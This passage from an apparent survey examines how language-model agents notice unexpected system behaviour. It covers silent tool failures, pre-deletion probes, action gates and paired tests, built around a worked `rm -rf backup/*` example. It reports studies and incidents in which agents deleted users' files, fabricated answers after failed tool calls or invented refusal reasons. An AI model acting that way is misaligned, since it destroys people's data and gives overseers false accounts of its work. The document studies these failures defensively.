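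The same study gives some support for using probabilities to detect changed behaviour. Che and colleagues measured how much higher a log-probability each version gave the real next observation than a mismatched one. Training on real observations made this difference 9.2 nats larger than training on mismatched ones did. A predictor that has learned the environment can therefore give wrong results a much lower probability than correct ones, at least when the wrong results come from an unrelated step. A changed system may produce results that differ much less from the predicted ones.

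### Correct text and a wrong state

A language model can correctly predict the text an action returns and still be wrong about what the action does. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 tool calls in 167 simulated systems, such as one that manages investment funds. Seven language models each received the tool's source code and the system's complete state before the call, and had to predict both the tool's reply and every change to the stored data.

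When a call left the data unchanged, the models predicted the resulting state correctly 97% to 100% of the time. When a call changed something, they were completely right only 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls with one change, and no model got above 4% for calls with five. Many predictions for the larger updates listed no changes.

In calls with at least three changes, four of the models predicted the exact reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. For example, a model might correctly expect a message that an order has been updated but miss the resulting changes to the stock and the customer's balance. The surprise would then be low, because the detector compares only text.

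These figures somewhat understate the models' ability. Some fields, such as timestamps, depend on the moment of execution, so no model could predict them, and a prediction failed if even one field was wrong. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But they had the full state and the source code, while an agent usually has neither. An agent would have to reconstruct the state from the history, and could make further errors in doing so.

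### When the predictor makes the same assumptions

A predictor and an agent based on similar language models can easily make the same mistake. In an ALFWorld example from Long and colleagues, an agent used a `put` command that the real environment doesn't support. A language model simulating the environment from a plain prompt generated a message that the object was in place, and the agent continued from there. Agents completed 97% of their tasks in this simulation, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. With Trace2Env, the figures were 88% and 85%.

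Asking such a simulator beforehand whether an action will work therefore adds little protection. Comparing its prediction with the real result still helps, because the real environment rejects the command. But ALFWorld hasn't changed, so the mismatch comes from an error in the simulator. The running total can't distinguish simulator errors from changes in the environment, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

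The predictor may also lack the same facts that the agent lacks, because its prompt may leave out the evidence that decides the result, as *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* points out. Trace2Env treats any fact missing from its session record as unknown, and doesn't assume that a file exists because a similar one did in an earlier session. This avoids a false assumption about `backup`, but doesn't reveal whether `backup` is a link.

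### Different words for the same result

Systems can report the same result in many ways, and surprise depends on the wording as well as the content. Suppose a deletion succeeds with probability 0.9 and the tool reports success in one of ten equally likely wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.09 and a surprise of 2.4 nats, although success itself has a surprise of only 0.1 nats. Even if the detector allows for this on average, variation in wording can hide a small change in content. The probability estimates may also be poor, as Oh and colleagues found for customers' messages.

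Exact comparison can also reject a prediction because of its format. In the test by Liu and colleagues, when a tool call failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted every time that the state would not change, but its predicted reply matched the actual reply only 15% of the time. It left out the structured wrapper that the tool puts around the error message.

A language model can judge whether two texts mean the same thing, but it can make mistakes. When the Qwen team trained its world model with such a judge, the world model learned to add phrases about how successful the operation had been, which raised its scores without improving its predictions. The team countered this partly by automatically checking content that had only one correct answer.

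It is often simpler for a detector to compare a few facts that software can extract reliably, such as the exit status, the number of records or the size of a directory. The operator has to choose these facts in advance, so the comparison can miss a change that appears elsewhere in the text.

### Silence and late alarms

The silence after `rm -rf backup/*` has the same surprise on machines A and B, so an agent that saw a 1% chance of a link before the deletion still sees 1% after it. Suppose the agent then runs `ls data`. On A, the listing is empty with a probability of only 0.001, for instance because another program has just moved the files. On B, it is certain to be empty. The predictor allows for both possibilities, so the probability it gives to an empty listing is

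$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.011$$

The result has a surprise of $-\log 0.011$, or about 4.5 nats, and raises the probability that `backup` was a link from 1% to 91%. This is strong evidence, but the agent gets it one command too late.

The deletion might not set off the alarm. With the CUSUM settings used earlier, it adds $4.5 - 2 - 0.5 = 2$ to the total, which is half the threshold. A separate baseline for short listings, which normally have almost no surprise, would bring the total close to 4. If the agent never lists `data` again, the deletion adds no evidence.

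A delay of eight actions can be acceptable when each action does little harm or is easy to reverse, as with an API that has started to return slightly outdated prices. When the actions are permanent deletions, even a delay of one action can be too long. But an alarm on one machine can still protect others. If a company has replaced the backup copies on 10,000 machines with links, the alarm from the first empty listing can stop the other agents, as long as the operator shares alarms and the agents don't all delete at the same time.

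The comparison can also happen before the files are lost if an earlier, harmless command gives a surprising result. On B, for example, the disk-usage total is too small to include a second copy of the files. If that total has a probability of 0.001 on A and 1 on B, the surprise is again 4.5 nats.

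## Whether agents react to signs that something is wrong

On machine B, where `backup` is a link to `data`, the disk-usage total is too small to include a second copy of the files. This evidence helps protect the files only if the agent reacts to it. An agent that deletes them anyway may never have received the evidence, may have received it in text that looked ordinary, or may have received clear evidence and not used it.

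| Evidence in the history | Example on machine B | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent has run only `ls` | Another command |
| In ordinary-looking results | `du` reports totals that leave no room for a copy | Comparing results with each other |
| Plain | `ls -l` prints `backup -> data` | Getting the agent to use what it has read |

An operator who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know which of these happened, because the remedies differ.

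### Files lost after a failed command

Accident reports often don't show whether the agent reacted to signs that something was wrong. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a directory and move its contents into a new one. According to Gupta's account, relayed in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent ran `mkdir` to create the new directory, the command failed, and the agent carried on as if the directory existed. It then moved the files. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the destination's name, so each file overwrote the one before it and only the last survived.

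The agent ignored plain evidence of a failure if `mkdir` returned an error message, but had no such evidence if the command returned nothing. In its closing message, which a commenter quoted in a discussion copied on frontpage, the agent said that the command had "likely failed silently". That is weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's explanation. Gupta also warned that the technical analysis was written with AI help and that they knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. Whether or not `mkdir` returned an error, a directory listing afterwards would have shown that the new directory was missing before the agent moved any files.

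### Error messages and plausible wrong values

In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows what text reached the agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. In four-fifths of the trials, Kraishan set software between the agent and its tools to introduce one fault. Three kinds of fault came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was a silent failure, in which the call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the usual format. For example, the software changed a number by 20 to 60% or dropped an item from a list. Some faults never occurred because the agent didn't call the affected tool, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

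A language model that wasn't told which trials had faults then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message. It judged that the agent had treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, 58.8% with a wrong value, and 26.8% with no fault. The rates for the three kinds of error message were between 91.2% and 91.6%.

The 26.8% matters because agents would have reported some problems after a wrong value even if the value had been right. Suppose these reports are independent of the wrong value, and let $d$ be the share of the remaining trials in which the wrong value itself prompted a report. Then

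$$0.588 = 0.268 + (1 - 0.268)\,d$$

and $d$ is about 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for error messages. These are rough estimates, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 46% to 71% for wrong values and from 18% to 37% for normal results.

If an agent's complaints are used as a warning, the 26.8% is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 1 result in 100 is wrong. Among 10,000 results, the agents would complain about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 2% of the complaints would be about wrong results.

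Agents let wrong values pass without comment in 41% of trials, but not always through inattention. An agent can notice a fuel level above the tank's capacity, but a share price that is 30% too high may contradict nothing it has read. The 58.8% figure covers both situations. The measure also depends on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The judging model agreed with a human reader on 86% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

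Wrong values hardly affected the final state of the environment. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. The call worked as usual and the fault changed only the text it returned, so an agent could give the user a wrong figure and still leave the system as it should be.

### Answers built on partial data

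Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined the final answers of four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault, but every task had another way to get the answer. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents' success rates ranged from 19% to 68%. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended in what the researchers call confident fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In the other failed runs, the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

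The kind of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did. Runs ended in fabrication 38.3% of the time when a tool returned only part of the data, and 15.3% of the time when the operating system denied permission. In 78.1% of the runs where permission was denied, the agent reported the problem or gave no result. In one run with partial data, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, because the agent added real numbers correctly and its only mistake was to assume it had all of them.

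Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned at a fixed point in each task, to separate the effect of the content from that of the fault's position. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, in 19.8% when it returned an empty but valid result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

Most of these agents accepted faulty data the first time they received it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and it fabricated an answer in 27.8% of those 554 runs. Too few agents retried more than once to show whether more retries would have helped, but they probably wouldn't have in this experiment, because the faults persisted when the agent tried again.

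### Failures marked as successes

Many tools return a status field along with the data. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how much this field matters. They asked a model for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and always made the tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the result didn't support or refused for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy.

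When the status was `error`, none of the answers under the standard prompt were dishonest. When the status was `ok`, 45.3% were dishonest if the value had been replaced with `[REDACTED]`, 23.3% if it was corrupted and 3.5% if the response broke off before reaching it. Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. Some of the dishonest answers only repeated the unreadable text as if it were the balance, which a user would probably recognise as a fault.

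Truncated results caused the fewest dishonest answers here but the most fabrication in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, probably because the missing data was easier to notice in one experiment than in the other. A response that stops before the balance is obviously incomplete, whereas half a table of sales looks like a complete table.

This may also explain why added instructions worked in some experiments and failed in others:

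| Added instruction | What the researchers measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether each result is as expected (Kraishan) | Wrong values that agents noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Report unavailable data and never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrication after partial data | 38% | 40% |
| The same instruction | Fabrication after a permission error | 15% | 6% |
| State `OK` or `FAILED` before answering (Sethi and colleagues) | Dishonest answers after unusable results | 14.1% | 0.9% |

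The instructions helped when the result itself showed that something had failed, but not when the agent had to work this out by comparing the result with other information. The wording also mattered. Two other instructions from Sethi and colleagues told the model to verify the result but didn't ask for a status line, which gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. These instructions lowered the rate only to 4.5% and 6.5%.

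Dishonest answers also became less common when the status line was added to the standard prompts of three frameworks for building agents. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. However, every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have looked perfect. The experiment therefore can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. The status line also wouldn't help on machine B, because `rm -rf backup/*` succeeds there and `OK` would be the correct status.

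### Silent failures in working tools

These researchers introduced the faults themselves, so their results don't show how often real tools fail silently. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for existing failures in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They checked 198 test cases on 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the tools' APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the software that connects an API to the agent.

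Missing data was the most common problem. One API left the organism field empty for a metabolic model, although the database's website showed it. A wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. An agent that reads only the wrapper's output has no sign that this field exists. In a few cases, the agent had the data but misread it, for instance by describing a statistical significance score as a general measure of confidence.

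The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases, but the researchers warn that the proportions aren't representative. They searched documentation and bug reports for likely failures, chose tools where they had found some, and wrote test cases to reproduce them. The audit shows that silent failures occur in tools that scientists use, without anyone planting them, but how common they are in ordinary use remains unknown.

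### Solutions that agents saw and did not use

Agents can also fail to use plain evidence. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software, they put the solution in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps, they added a command whose documentation says that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted a solution as used if the agent so much as opened the file. Three models gave these results:

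| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution or its description | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The last column counts all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the solution. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used 46% of the solutions it saw, and the other two models used about 63%. The gap between seeing a solution and using it was much larger on the other benchmarks. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b read the description of the command in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

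Agents were less likely to use a planted solution when they had extra tools. When Engländer and colleagues added a file-editing tool to a plain command line, gpt-oss-120b solved more SWE-Bench tasks (50.9%, up from 46.9%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (11.3%, down from 17.4%). The same pattern appeared in all four combinations of model and harness that they tested. They suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around.

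On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used more of the solutions it saw when it reasoned more, from 18% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46% at its highest. In AppWorld, it used practically none at any setting.

Results from the other experiments are mixed on whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But when Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 percentage points lower. They changed their next action more often but did not recover more often. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, and only one pair showed a clear difference. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

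Narrow training can also make agents less likely to use unexpected information, though it doesn't always. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained version solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (3.7% compared with 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more. On SWE-Bench, however, a version trained on similar software tasks used the planted solution more often than the version trained on terminal tasks (21.5% of runs compared with 14.8%).

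Prompts helped somewhat. On Terminal-Bench, telling agents to explore and to investigate every file they found raised the share of runs in which they used the solution from 23% to 37%. In a separate test, the researchers added a message when the solution appeared, asking the agent whether anything it had seen might be relevant. This raised the share to 53%. An operator can't easily copy that, because the software has to detect when something important has appeared.

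### Whether ignoring a planted answer is good conduct

An agent that leaves a planted answer alone may be doing the right thing. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug may not want it to copy an unexplained file, and running an unknown script is risky. If agents ignore the solutions for these reasons, they are showing restraint.

Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify runs in which either of two agents saw the solution but didn't use it, based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each sighting. The model found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 50% of runs, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution but didn't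 plan to look at it.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs when the researchers put it in a file called `README.md`, almost the same as the 37.1% for `solution.sh`. Agents have no reason to avoid a file named `README.md`, so this is evidence against the idea that the model had learned in training to leave solution files alone. Its written reasoning couldn't rule that out, because such reasoning is an incomplete record. Reluctance to run an unknown script doesn't explain the unused solutions either, because opening the file to read it would have counted as use.

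Inattention therefore better explains the results of the file-based tests. The objection is stronger for AppWorld, where calling a command that returns the answer looks much more like cheating, and where more reasoning made no difference.

It is less clear how far these results apply to warnings. An agent that ignores a planted solution can still complete the task, so ignoring it may do little harm. The line `backup -> data` concerns the directory the agent is about to empty, so the agent might pay more attention to it than to a stray file. Even then, it would have to work out that `backup/*` leads to the live files, and then change its plan.

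## Checking the system before an irreversible action

An operator can make the agent check the system before every action it can't undo, such as deleting files or sending a payment, even when nothing in the text looks wrong. Because the kind of action triggers the check, the agent also checks on machine B, where `backup` is a link to `data` and the listing looks ordinary. The agent's confidence would be a poor trigger, because it is the same on both machines.

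### From an assumption to a probe

A probe is an action that an agent takes to learn how the system behaves, preferably one that changes nothing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the assumption that makes the action safe.
2. Find a probe that gives a different result if the assumption is false.
3. Run the probe.
4. Act if the assumption holds and stop if it is false. Ask the user if the result is unclear or no probe exists.

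One assumption behind `rm -rf backup/*` is that `backup` is not a link. The agent can check this by running `readlink backup`. On machine B, the command prints `data`. On machine A, it prints no path and returns an error status because `backup` is not a link. The agent can then delete the copies on A and leave the files on B alone.

A trailing slash ruins the `readlink` check, because `readlink backup/` makes the system follow the link first and so prints no path on either machine. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent investigating a new material should choose its experiments. It should predict the result of each candidate experiment under every rival hypothesis, then run the most informative one. An agent that did this here would see that `ls backup` is useless, because it prints the same names whether `backup` is a copy or a link.

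The assumption also has to be broad enough to cover other dangerous setups. On a third machine, `data` could be a link to `backup`. `readlink backup` would print no path, as on machine A, and the deletion would destroy the live files. A bind mount, which makes one directory appear in two places, would have the same effect without any link. The agent needs to know whether the two names lead to the same directory. On Linux, `stat -L -c '%d:%i' data backup` prints the numbers that identify each directory, and they match in all of these cases.

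### What a check is worth

The benefit of a check depends on what the agent would do without it. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) traces the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966, and uses it to decide when an agent should ask its user a question.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that `backup` is a link, deleting the live files would mean losing 5,000 minutes of work, and a perfect check takes 0.1 minutes. Deleting without a check has an expected loss of $0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 50$ minutes. The check prevents this loss and takes 0.1 minutes, so it saves an expected 49.9 minutes.

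The agent could also leave the directory alone without checking. If the user then needs 10 minutes to free the space another way, checking saves only about 10 minutes compared with leaving the directory alone.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, analyse this choice for imperfect checks. Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption is false, $L$ the loss if the agent acts anyway, $\kappa$ the cost of stopping, $c$ the cost of the check and $r$ the probability that the check gives the right answer. If the agent acts after a reassuring result and stops after a worrying one, the expected cost is

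$$c + p(1-r)L + \big[(1-p)(1-r) + pr\big]\kappa$$

The terms are the cost of the check, the loss from links that it misses, and the cost of stopping after true and false alarms. With the numbers above, the expected costs in minutes are:

| Choice | Perfect check | Check that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | 50 | 50 |
| Stop without checking | 10 | 10 |
| Check, then delete or stop | 0.2 | 6.2 |

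With the 90% check, the agent should delete without checking if the loss would be below about 130 minutes. Between 130 and about 8,800 minutes, it should check first. Above that, it should stop without checking, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk to make the check worthwhile. A perfect check that takes the same time remains worthwhile however large the loss is.

Wang and colleagues point out that a check is useful only if its result can change the decision. If the agent deletes the files whatever the 90% check shows, its expected loss is still 50 minutes, with 5 from cases with a reassuring result and 45 from cases with a worrying one. The check itself takes another 0.1 minutes.

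Making an action reversible can be better than checking it. If the files go to a recycle bin and restoring them takes 5 minutes, the expected loss from an unchecked deletion is 0.05 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks tool calls when there is no suitable way to undo them. The gate raised the average score of four of the six airline-service agents tested.

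Deleting data can do harm even if the data can be recovered. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, but the deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

A language model can make this kind of trade-off if someone supplies the numbers. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a game with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could commit to a box at once or check boxes first, and each check reduced the prize. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability that each box held the prize, and in 23% when it didn't. An operator who knows how often backup directories are links could put that figure in the agent's instructions.

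### Exploring a system before the first task

`readlink` settles one fact about one machine. An agent can also learn in advance how a system generally responds, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, call dynamics grounding. It takes place once for each website or set of functions, before any user's task:

1. A language model reads a description of the environment and writes exploratory goals, such as finding out what happens when someone searches for a flight without choosing a date.
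2. An agent pursues each goal and tries actions that it has not tried before.
3. After each action, a language model writes down what changed as a rule, for example that clicking "Go" opens a calendar. The agent sees the growing list of rules as it explores.
4. A reasoning model removes trivial and repeated rules.
5. The remaining rules go into the agent's prompt for every later task.

With ten rounds of exploration for each environment, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 30% to 35% on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and from 55.5% to 64% on a function-calling benchmark. The largest gain was on the 48 WebArena tasks that involve several sites, where success rose from 2% to 23%. GPT-4o mini also improved on WebArena, from 12% to 18%, but not on the multi-site tasks.

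GPT-4.1 did worse on three of the five sites. Its success rate fell from 48% to 45% on GitLab, from 37% to 33% on an online shop and from 31% to 27% on the shop's administration pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that rules add little when a site works as expected, and that the longer prompt may hinder the model. The reported overall gain of five points is also uncertain, because the results for the separate sites, weighted by the number of tasks, imply a rise from only about 34% to 35%.

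Exploration used about 7 million tokens per website, though that total is spread across later tasks. It could also do harm on a live system, because the agent tries new actions to see what happens. WebArena's websites are self-hosted test sites, where a mistaken purchase or deletion has no real consequences. On a production server, an agent testing `volumeDelete` could delete a real volume before learning that the deletion takes effect immediately.

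An operator can let the agent explore a disposable copy instead, but the copy may differ from the original in the way that matters. For example, `cp -rL` copies the files that links point to rather than the links themselves, so a copy of machine B would behave like machine A. The agent might also learn the general rule that `rm -rf backup/*` deletes files through a link and still not know whether `backup` is a link.

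### Checking that an API did what the request asked

An agent that sends a request to an API assumes the server acted on every part of it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this assumption by sending requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven mishandled at least one mistake without returning an error.

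Ten of the APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for all records. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a filter with a misspelled value, or returned fewer records per page than requested. The researchers sent only read requests, but an agent trying to delete "all expired records" through such an API could delete every record.

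Extra queries can reveal an ignored filter. One check repeats the query with a different filter value and looks for a change in the count. It caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the APIs had ignored. Another uses an invariant, a property that must hold if the API works correctly. For two conditions $A$ and $B$,

$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \lnot B) = N(A)$$

where $N$ is the number of matching records. Suppose 120 samples come from tumours and 90 of these passed quality control. A correct API returns 90, 30 and 120. An API that ignores the second condition returns 120 each time, and $120 + 120 \neq 120$.

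Dip and colleagues then planted faults in a test API and asked seven open-weight models to count records. The harness checked each count against the invariant and responded to failures in different ways:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent, which could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
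| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Warnings alone did little to reduce wrong answers, consistent with earlier evidence that agents often fail to act on signs of trouble. Allowing models to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers substantially, but only when combined with a warning. When the prompt allowed this answer but gave no evidence, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Even with both the warning and the permission, 0% to 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the model, so withholding the count was more dependable.

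When there was a fault, withholding lowered the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, because agents mostly answered that they couldn't determine the count. Checking the invariant also can't reveal faults that leave the sum intact. On six new kinds of fault, the checks reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Software can also learn invariants from normal responses, such as the type of a field or a relation between two numbers. Learned invariants can be wrong, so the harness only issued a warning when a result broke one. These invariants hardly helped detect wrong counts, because a wrong count looks like any other count. A monitor based on them raised warnings in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

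### Blocking changes that the rules forbid

Some systems carry out any well-formed request, even one that their owner's rules forbid. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies this in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The tool for cancelling a reservation doesn't check the fare rules, so the agent has to apply them itself. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

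The researchers added four gates, short programs that read the database before the agent changes anything. Each gate allows the change or rejects it with a reason. For example, one checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. The gates are deterministic, so they always give the same result for the same request and data.

The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most failures remained, with the total falling from 176 to 145 in the 250-run experiment. In one task, the agent kept making requests that the gate rejected and never found a permitted alternative.

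Gates can also protect against deception because they check the database rather than the conversation. In one task, the simulated user gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded in at most 1 of 16.

The gates varied widely in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 requests, all correctly, and accounted for most of the improvement. The gate for baggage rules blocked 42 requests, only 2 of them correctly. With GPT-5.2, the four gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

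Gates brought no improvement in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues let a request go ahead whenever a gate crashed, but an operator would probably want a crashed gate to block a permanent deletion.

### Missing assumptions and unsafe probes

A check protects only against problems that someone thought of. The `stat` command can show that `backup` and `data` are different directories, but not that the files in `data` are intact. If they are corrupted, an agent that deletes `backup` may be deleting the only good copy.

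Wang and colleagues use a language model and a set of rules to list the assumptions behind each action. In tests on unfamiliar tools, domains and wording, this method found 92% to 96% of the critical assumptions. Harmful actions still went ahead in 8% to 15% of cases. Their system can remove irrelevant assumptions from the list, but it can't add one that neither the model nor the rules proposed.

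A check can also test the wrong thing. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a tool that checks a shell command before it runs, testing whether the syntax is valid, the named program exists and the options are valid. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. But `rm -rf backup/*` is valid on both machines, so these checks give no reason to stop it.

Some checks that look read-only change the system. Opening a one-time link can use it up, and opening a message can mark it as read. An agent might try to preview a deletion by adding `dry_run=true` to an API request. If the API doesn't recognise the parameter and ignores it, the request will delete the data.

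Even repeating a request to see whether the answer stays the same can do harm. When Dip and colleagues' harness sent every call twice, it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate, read-only account for test requests.

### Systems that change after the check

Another program could replace `backup` with a link after the agent runs `readlink` but before it deletes the files. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem in language-model agents. Agents are particularly vulnerable because the model has to process the result of the check before it writes the next command, which delays the action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same delay in agents that use web browsers and proposes checking again immediately before the action.

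Such measures help only partly. *Mind the Gap* combined rewritten prompts, system-state monitoring and merged tools. The combination reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

In a shell such as Bash, the agent can put the check and the deletion into one line. `[ backup -ef data ] || rm -rf backup/*` skips the deletion if `backup` and `data` refer to the same directory. This shortens the gap between the check and the deletion from seconds to a small fraction of a second, but doesn't eliminate it.

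Some actions can include their own check. For example, an agent can edit a file by line number ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting the text to be replaced. In Althoubi's tests, when a line had been inserted or removed beforehand, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that required an exact match with the quoted text never changed the wrong place. If the text had changed, the edit failed and the agent could try again.

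### The cost of checking everything

Wang and colleagues compared three policies on 100 AppWorld tasks, with and without outdated information in the agent's memory:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Cases with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.0% |
| Check everything | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Check when the expected benefit exceeds the cost | 28.0% | 7.9% |

Checking everything prevented the most harm, but it let only 55% of the safe actions go ahead. The selective policy kept most of the safety benefit and completed far more tasks. A simpler policy that chose its checks in advance did about as well as the selective one, but it did more checking. It completed 30.5% of tasks, with harm in 8.4% of cases.

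Questions also take up the user's time. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) values a question by how much worse the agent's plan could be without the answer, so a question has no value if its answer wouldn't change the plan.

When steps are limited, each probe also uses a step that could have advanced the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested ways of choosing probes under such a limit, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. In a simulation of interdependent tools, 31% of the agent's beliefs about the system were correct at the end with probing at regular intervals. Choosing probes by their importance to the task and the next action raised this to 49%.

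Adding the age of each belief and the agent's stated uncertainty lowered the figure to 43%. However, leaving stated uncertainty out of the full score reduced the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%, so more accurate beliefs didn't come with more completed tasks.

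## Testing agents on systems that look alike and behave differently

An operator who adds a safeguard, such as a check before every deletion, still has to find out whether it works. An ordinary benchmark can't show this because its systems behave as the agent expects, so a safeguard that does nothing would pass. A paired test runs the same agent on two systems that look alike but differ in one fact. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, that fact caused the difference.

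### Building a pair

Machines A and B can form such a pair, because `backup` is a copy of `data` on A and a link to `data` on B. Both machines also hold 15 GB of old build files in a directory called `build`, and `ls` prints the same three names on each. Suppose the user gives the agent the same instruction on both machines, to free 10 GB without losing live data. After each run, the same grader script checks that 10 GB are free and that `customers.csv` and `orders.csv` still have their original contents.

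Two scripted solutions confirm that the pair is usable. Emptying `backup` passes on A and fails on B, so the change affects the result. Deleting `build` passes on B, so the task can still be solved. Without the build files, every agent would fail on B, and the test couldn't distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

The visible text has to stay the same because its format alone can affect how often an agent succeeds. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models on the puzzle game Sokoban, whose boards are rows of symbols. The boards had a perplexity of 163.9 for one of these models, compared with less than 12 for the text of ALFWorld and an online shop. When the researchers added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to each board, the model's success rate after training rose from 25.6% to 52.7%, although the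 game's rules were the same.

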